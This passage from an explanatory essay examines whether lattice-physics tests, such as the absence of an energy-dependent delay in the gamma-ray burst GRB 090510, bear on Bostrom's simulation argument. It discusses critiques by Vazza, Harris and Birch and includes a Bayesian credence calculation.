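Here g is the strength of the interaction between the two particles, and f describes how the graininess suppresses short waves. The integral cannot be negative, so for g = 1 the speed changes by at least 0.4%. The lattice spacing does not appear in the formula, so a finer lattice would not reduce the effect. Real particles interact with different strengths, and Collins and colleagues estimate that the particles' top speeds would differ by 0.1% to 10%. Observations show that these speeds agree to better than one part in 10²⁰.

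If this is right, it is a much stronger objection to a grid than any timing limit. Without some new protective mechanism, the only solution they see is fine-tuning, which means choosing the theory's basic parameters so precisely that the errors cancel to about twenty decimal places. Physicists regard this as unacceptable in a fundamental theory. It is less of a problem for a simulation, because a programmer could set the parameters to make relativity hold.

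Beane and colleagues instead base their reply on the symmetry of the grid. Ordinary lattice QCD works in Euclidean spacetime, which treats time as a fourth dimension of space, so the grid's time axis is interchangeable with its three space axes. A top speed is in effect a conversion factor between space and time, and this symmetry fixes it at the same value for every particle. Quantum effects cannot change this, because they respect the symmetry too.

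The reply holds only for Euclidean calculations, as Beane and colleagues note in a footnote. Collins, Perez and Sudarsky, in *Lorentz Invariance Violation and its Role in Quantum Gravity Phenomenology*, explain why the reply fails for a grid in ordinary space whose contents evolve in real time. Such a grid has its own rest frame, and nothing makes time interchangeable with space, so the parameters need fine-tuning again.

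A Euclidean calculation generates many random arrangements of the fields rather than playing out a history, and physicists average over those arrangements to get measurable quantities. In a comment on Aaronson's post about fermion doubling, a reader called Moshe argued that no single run is identical to what happens in nature, so we could not imagine ourselves existing in any of them. Aaronson replied that the need for many runs might be "just an implementation detail". Whether he is right depends on what it takes for a computation to contain a world, which physics alone cannot settle. Most people imagine a simulation that computes events one after another, and Euclidean symmetry does not protect that kind.

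### The weak force

Nobody has yet put all of known physics on a grid. The main obstacle, apart from gravity, is the weak nuclear force, which acts preferentially on left-handed particles. Handedness is how a particle's spin relates to its direction of motion, and a simple grid cannot keep left-handed and right-handed particles separate.

The problem comes from how a computer estimates the slope of a wave. If it compares the values on either side of a point, a wave that flips sign from each point to the next appears to have no slope, because both neighbours have the same value. The most jagged wave on the grid then behaves like a smooth one, and the simulation contains an extra particle. This is called fermion doubling (fermions are the particles of matter, such as electrons and quarks). Every left-handed particle has a right-handed twin, and making the grid finer does not remove the twin.

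The equations that Beane and colleagues use include an extra term that removes the twins but mixes left-handed and right-handed particles. The same term also causes the error in the magnetism of electrons and muons. A simulation that could handle the weak force would have to keep left-handed and right-handed particles separate, so it would probably lack this error, and the limits from the muon and the fine-structure constant would become much weaker. Beane and colleagues assume that someone will eventually find a way to do this.

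The physicist David Tong has presented fermion doubling as an argument against the simulation hypothesis, although Aaronson notes that Tong called the claim "clickbait". Aaronson considers fermion doubling a technical problem with technical solutions. Some methods add an extra dimension to the grid, which places left-handed particles on one boundary and their right-handed counterparts on a distant one. Nobody has proved that these methods always work, but some experts told him that a convincing lattice simulation of all the known forces except gravity might be within reach. He adds that some other kind of computation might succeed even if every lattice method failed.

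## Why does this not test Bostrom's simulation argument?

Bostrom's argument compares the number of minds like ours that run on computers with the number that run on brains. It does not depend on how the computers work, so it does not require a lattice simulation, which would compute the whole universe from its basic physics and produce people as a by-product.

### The argument of 2003

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, assumes that a computer could produce conscious experience if it reproduced the workings of a brain in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses. A "posthuman" civilization, which has developed most of the technology that physical law permits, could then run ancestor-simulations. Each of these reproduces the entire mental history of humankind. The fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

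f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

- f_P is the fraction of human-level civilizations that survive to become posthuman.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations and have the resources to do so.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilization runs.

The 1 in the denominator stands for each civilization's original, unsimulated history. The average number of people in such a history would appear in every term, so it cancels.

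Bostrom estimates that an ancestor-simulation would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. He multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain, which gives about ten times more than his estimate, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second, so it could simulate human history in a tiny fraction of a second, and N_I could therefore be enormous.

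Suppose that one civilization in a hundred becomes posthuman, that one in a hundred of those is interested, and that each interested one runs a million ancestor-simulations. Then f_P f_I N_I is 100, and f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%. To avoid a result like this, at least one of the first two fractions must be extremely small. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these propositions is true:

1. Almost no human-level civilizations become posthuman (f_P ≈ 0).
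2. Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor-simulations (f_I ≈ 0).
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations (f_sim ≈ 1).

A further step leads from the fraction to what each of us should believe. Bostrom calls it the bland indifference principle:

Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

Cr is credence, or degree of belief, and SIM is the hypothesis that one lives in a simulation. If we knew that 99% of people like us live in simulations, each of us should be 99% confident of living in one. Bostrom compares this to carrying a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 60% of people carry it, someone who has not taken a test should be 60% confident of carrying it.

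The principle holds only if we have no information that separates simulated minds from unsimulated ones, and a physical measurement could provide some. If people in simulations typically saw energetic light arrive late, and we do not, we would have to take that difference into account when estimating the chance that we are simulated. Whether the measurement of GRB 090510 provides such information depends on how many simulated people would have seen a lag.

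### Grain without a grid

Even a simulation that computed all of spacetime point by point need not produce a lag. Causal set theory replaces the grid with randomly scattered points and a record of which points can influence which. In flat, empty spacetime, the expected number of points in a region depends only on its spacetime volume, on which all observers agree. Bombelli, Henson and Sorkin (2006) prove in *Discreteness without symmetry breaking* that such a scattering does not single out any state of motion. Unlike a dot scattered on paper, a point scattered in spacetime has no nearest neighbour to give it a special direction. The separation between two events is close to zero whenever something moving at almost the speed of light could connect them, so the region within any given separation of a point has infinite volume and always contains more points. Without a special state of motion,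 a photon's speed cannot depend on its energy.

Causal sets show that graininess and relativity are compatible, but it is less clear that a computer could use such a scattering. The theorem strictly applies only to infinite flat spacetime, whereas a finite memory could hold only a finite region, whose edges would pick out directions. Bombelli and colleagues also show that no rule consistent with Lorentz invariance can link each point to a finite number of others, so a program could not update each point from a few neighbours, as it can on a cubic grid. Physicists also dispute how much symmetry the theorem guarantees. *Are There Testable Discrete Poincaré Invariant Physical Theories?* (2018) accepts that a typical scattering has no preferred state of motion, but argues that it can define a preferred direction in space once someone has chosen two suitable events. *Symmetry-breaking and zero-one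 laws* (2019) extends the original result and proves, for example, that a random scattering cannot pick out a special lattice of points.

### Simulating what people see

A more important gap between the burst limits and Bostrom's argument is that his simulators do not compute the whole universe in detail. He considers simulating the entire universe down to the quantum level "obviously infeasible" without radically new physics. An ancestor-simulation needs only enough detail to keep its inhabitants from noticing irregularities. The simulators can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant astronomical objects in highly compressed form. Because they can track what everyone believes, they know when someone is about to make a measurement and can fill in the detail just in time. If something goes wrong, they can edit the witnesses' brains, or rewind a few seconds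 and rerun the simulation.

For GRB 090510, such a simulation would have to produce only the record of a detection, consisting of the arrival time, energy and direction of each of well over a hundred high-energy photons, along with the light curve at lower energies. It would not have to simulate neutron stars or light crossing space for billions of years. At a generous 1,000 bits per photon, the high-energy list would hold less data than one person's senses can take in during a hundredth of a second, by Bostrom's estimate of 10⁸ bits per second.

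Consistency would be harder to achieve, because Fermi's records would have to agree with those of the other satellites and with the redshift that astronomers measured from the ground, and still hold up when people reanalysed them years later. But a program that generated the photon list from the ordinary equations of relativity would include no lag, so the list would pass the timing tests.

Bostrom answers the lattice proposal in his 2025 FAQ. He sees little reason to think that superintelligent simulators would use such a crude technique, and calls a uniform grid across the observable universe "wildly computationally profligate". He expects them to use something more like generative AI, which would create plausible sensory impressions from rough representations of people's immediate surroundings. If necessary, they could alter the readings of measuring devices. He is also sceptical of reports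 of glitches, because hallucination, misremembering and fraud would produce them whether or not we live in a simulation, and competent simulators could prevent real glitches or erase the memory of them.

Bostrom adds that, as Beane and colleagues note, physicists now routinely use improved methods that remove the kind of trace the team proposes to look for. This slightly overstates their concession. They say that such improvement "masks much of our ability to probe" whether we live in a simulation, but they make an exception for the grid's effect on the relation between energy and momentum and for the maximum energy it allows, which are the basis of their cosmic-ray test. Bostrom's main point does not depend on the concession, because a simulation that fills in only what people observe has no universal grid to improve.

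### How much should the missing lag change our minds?

Let s be someone's credence that we live in a simulation before they learn about the burst, and let q be the share of that credence that belongs to simulations on a coarse lattice. Assume that a coarse lattice would certainly have produced a visible lag and that an unsimulated universe would certainly not. The probability of seeing no lag is then s(1 − q) from the remaining simulations plus 1 − s from the unsimulated universe, which adds up to 1 − sq. By Bayes' theorem, the credence after seeing no lag is

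P(SIM | no lag) = s(1 − q) / (1 − sq)

The starting value is a matter of judgement. In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, Kipping (2020) combines Bostrom's first two propositions into one hypothesis, that nobody runs such simulations. He gives it the same prior probability as its opposite and finds that the chance we live in a simulation is slightly below 50%. In 2003, Bostrom suggested dividing credence roughly evenly among all three propositions, which puts the chance at about a third if proposition 3 is treated as equivalent to our living in a simulation. In his FAQ, he declines to give a number. The table uses both starting values.

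| Share on a coarse lattice, q | Credence in a simulation, starting from 0.5 | Proposition 3, starting from an even split | Propositions 1 and 2, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.495 | 0.329 | 0.336 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.048 | 0.476 |

If q is 0.02, the burst barely lowers the probability of proposition 3. If q is 0.5, the burst lowers it considerably, but the other two propositions gain whatever probability proposition 3 loses, so Bostrom's conclusion that at least one of the three is true is unaffected. Someone who was already almost certain of proposition 3 would barely change their mind. If 999,999 people in a million live in simulations, half of them on coarse lattices, the missing lag lowers a person's credence that they are in a simulation only from 0.999999 to 0.999998.

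The calculation slightly overstates the burst's evidence against a simulation, because it leaves out the chance of a lag in an unsimulated universe, which is what physicists timed the burst to look for. If the prior chance of such a lag was r, the absence of a lag multiplies the odds of a simulation by (1 − q)/(1 − r). If r is larger than q, the result counts slightly in favour of a simulation.

The answer therefore depends on q, the chance that a simulation uses a rigid grid coarse enough for us to have noticed. If the grid is rigid, it is quite likely to be that coarse, because finer grids need so much more computing that the same computing power can run many more coarse simulations than fine ones.

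The case for a rigid grid is weaker. Beane and colleagues expect early simulations to use the methods that need the least computation. They also point out that a lattice is the only known way to define the theory of the strong force consistently, which suggests to them that lattices may have a fundamental role. And they imagine that simulators might want to explore the roughly 10⁵⁰⁰ different universes that string theory may allow, which would require simulating real physics. Someone who finds this convincing could reasonably set q at 0.5.

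But the same paper predicts that our descendants will save resources with methods such as grids that adapt to the scale of whatever they are simulating. The share also has to be measured in minds rather than programs. Bostrom notes in the FAQ that the same computing power can run vastly more simplified simulations than comprehensive ones. A lattice universe would need an enormous number of inhabited planets to make up the difference, so a q of 0.02 seems too high.

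### Do experiments push the cost back up?

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza doubts that a convincing simulation could be so cheap. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculates what three simulations would require if the simulators' universe had the same physics as ours:

- **The visible universe down to the Planck length:** storing the data would take more energy than the universe contains.
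- **The Earth down to the Planck length:** merely setting up the simulation would mean converting all the stars of a typical globular cluster into energy.
- **A low-resolution Earth,** just detailed enough to account for the most energetic neutrinos that detectors have recorded: setting it up would take about as much energy as the Sun radiates in two minutes. But even a black hole working as a computer would take geological ages to simulate one second.

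None of these is the kind of simulation that Bostrom describes. In his conclusion, Vazza considers a simulation of brain activity alone. He argues that people can share a consistent experience only if the simulation contains a consistent model of the world. He thinks that once people start doing physics experiments, this model quickly grows into a detailed Earth that is infeasible to simulate.

Bostrom replies in the FAQ that criticisms which assume a fully comprehensive simulation "miss the point". Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. In *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a Simulism post based on that commentary, they object that Vazza asserts the growth in required resources without arguing for it, and that the world has to be consistent only where someone looks. Cannon (2025), in *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the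 Simulation*, likewise suggests that a simulation could store compressed descriptions and add detail on demand.

Vazza's worry is partly justified. A program can't always work out the right result of an experiment without doing a long calculation, and people can check many results independently. In 2003, Bostrom made an exception for computers for this reason, since a simulation may have to represent them continuously, down to their individual logic elements. He thought there would be enough computing power for this, but added in a footnote that simulating our machines might eventually take more computing power than simulating our nervous systems.

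Gamma-ray bursts would be much easier to fake, because nobody can visit the source and the evidence consists of records from a few instruments. Vazza accepts in a footnote that a simulator who could model the Earth would need only a modest amount of extra computing to produce fake data for astrophysicists.

After the commentary appeared, Vazza (2026) wrote on Mastodon that he stood by his conclusion. A follow-up, apparently also his, says that he tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test, and that he could not find a way to test solipsistic versions or those in which the simulators' universe is entirely different from ours.

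### The risk of being shut down

In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris assumes that nobody has ever observed a glitch, but does not treat this as evidence that our world is real. Glitches are probably more common in simulations run inside other simulations. But there may be so many of these nested simulations that they still include most glitch-free worlds, and Harris doubts we have a reliable way to tell.

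He argues instead for Bostrom's second proposition. A civilization that cannot rule out living in a simulation has a strong reason not to run simulations of its own. The extra load might exhaust the computers its world depends on, or lead whoever owns them to switch it off. Every civilization in this position can reason the same way, so few will take the risk.

Bostrom's FAQ does not mention Harris, but it discusses the computing power that nested simulations would require. Simulators could stop a simulated civilization from using too much of it, or end the civilization without necessarily ending the individuals in it. This makes the danger less dire for individuals, but an ambitious civilization would still have something to fear. Even if Harris is right, his argument supports one of Bostrom's three propositions, which is consistent with Bostrom's claim that at least one is true.

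### Selective scepticism

In *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism* (2012), the philosopher Jonathan Birch objects to how Bostrom's argument treats evidence. Bostrom relies on physics to show how powerful future computers could be, but the indifference principle requires us to have no evidence about whether our own bodies are physical. Birch argues that if we can learn the limits of computation from our observations, we should also be able to learn from them that we have real hands.

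Bostrom answers this type of objection in the FAQ, without naming Birch. If we are not in a simulation, our evidence about computing is sound and the argument works as intended. If we are in one, the third proposition is true. Either way, at least one of the three propositions is true.

Birch anticipated this reply. A person could be in a simulation even if most people are not, because the computers in the outside world might be too weak to run many simulations. It follows only that either this person is in a simulation or one of the three propositions is true. Birch shows that this weaker conclusion does not determine how confident the person should be in either possibility.

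Birch is right under the 2003 wording, in which the third proposition is about the fraction of people who live in simulations. The FAQ's wording, "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation", fits Bostrom's reply better, but it no longer includes a fraction that the indifference principle could apply to.

If we follow Birch and let physical evidence count, the burst data count too. But they do little to show that our world is not a simulation, because we would expect the same data in a simulation that reproduces relativity.

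### Is the hypothesis untestable?

Bostrom argues in the FAQ that observations could count for or against a simulation even if simulators can fake any instrument reading. Some would settle the question in favour of a simulation, such as a window popping up in front of you with a message saying you are in one. Others would change the odds indirectly. If we discovered a danger that destroys nearly every advanced civilization, the first proposition would become more likely and the third less so. If we approached technological maturity without finding such a danger, the reverse would be true. He doubts that a simple experiment could show which proposition is true, but says the same of most theoretical science.

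This defends the simulation argument well, because the argument's premises about civilizations and computers are open to evidence. It is less effective in defending the idea that competent simulators are hiding every trace of their work. If they were, we would see exactly what we would see in an unsimulated world, so no physical measurement could count for or against the idea.

Bostrom thinks we should probably not run a test that would give clear evidence either way. He cites the philosopher Preston Greene, who argues that people who found out they were in a simulation would begin to diverge from unsimulated civilizations. If the simulators wanted to learn how real civilizations develop, the simulation would lose its value and they might shut it down. Bostrom also expects such a test to be hard to design, because the simulators could fake its results. He considers philosophical arguments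 safe, since simulated and unsimulated civilizations would both come up with them and draw the same conclusions.
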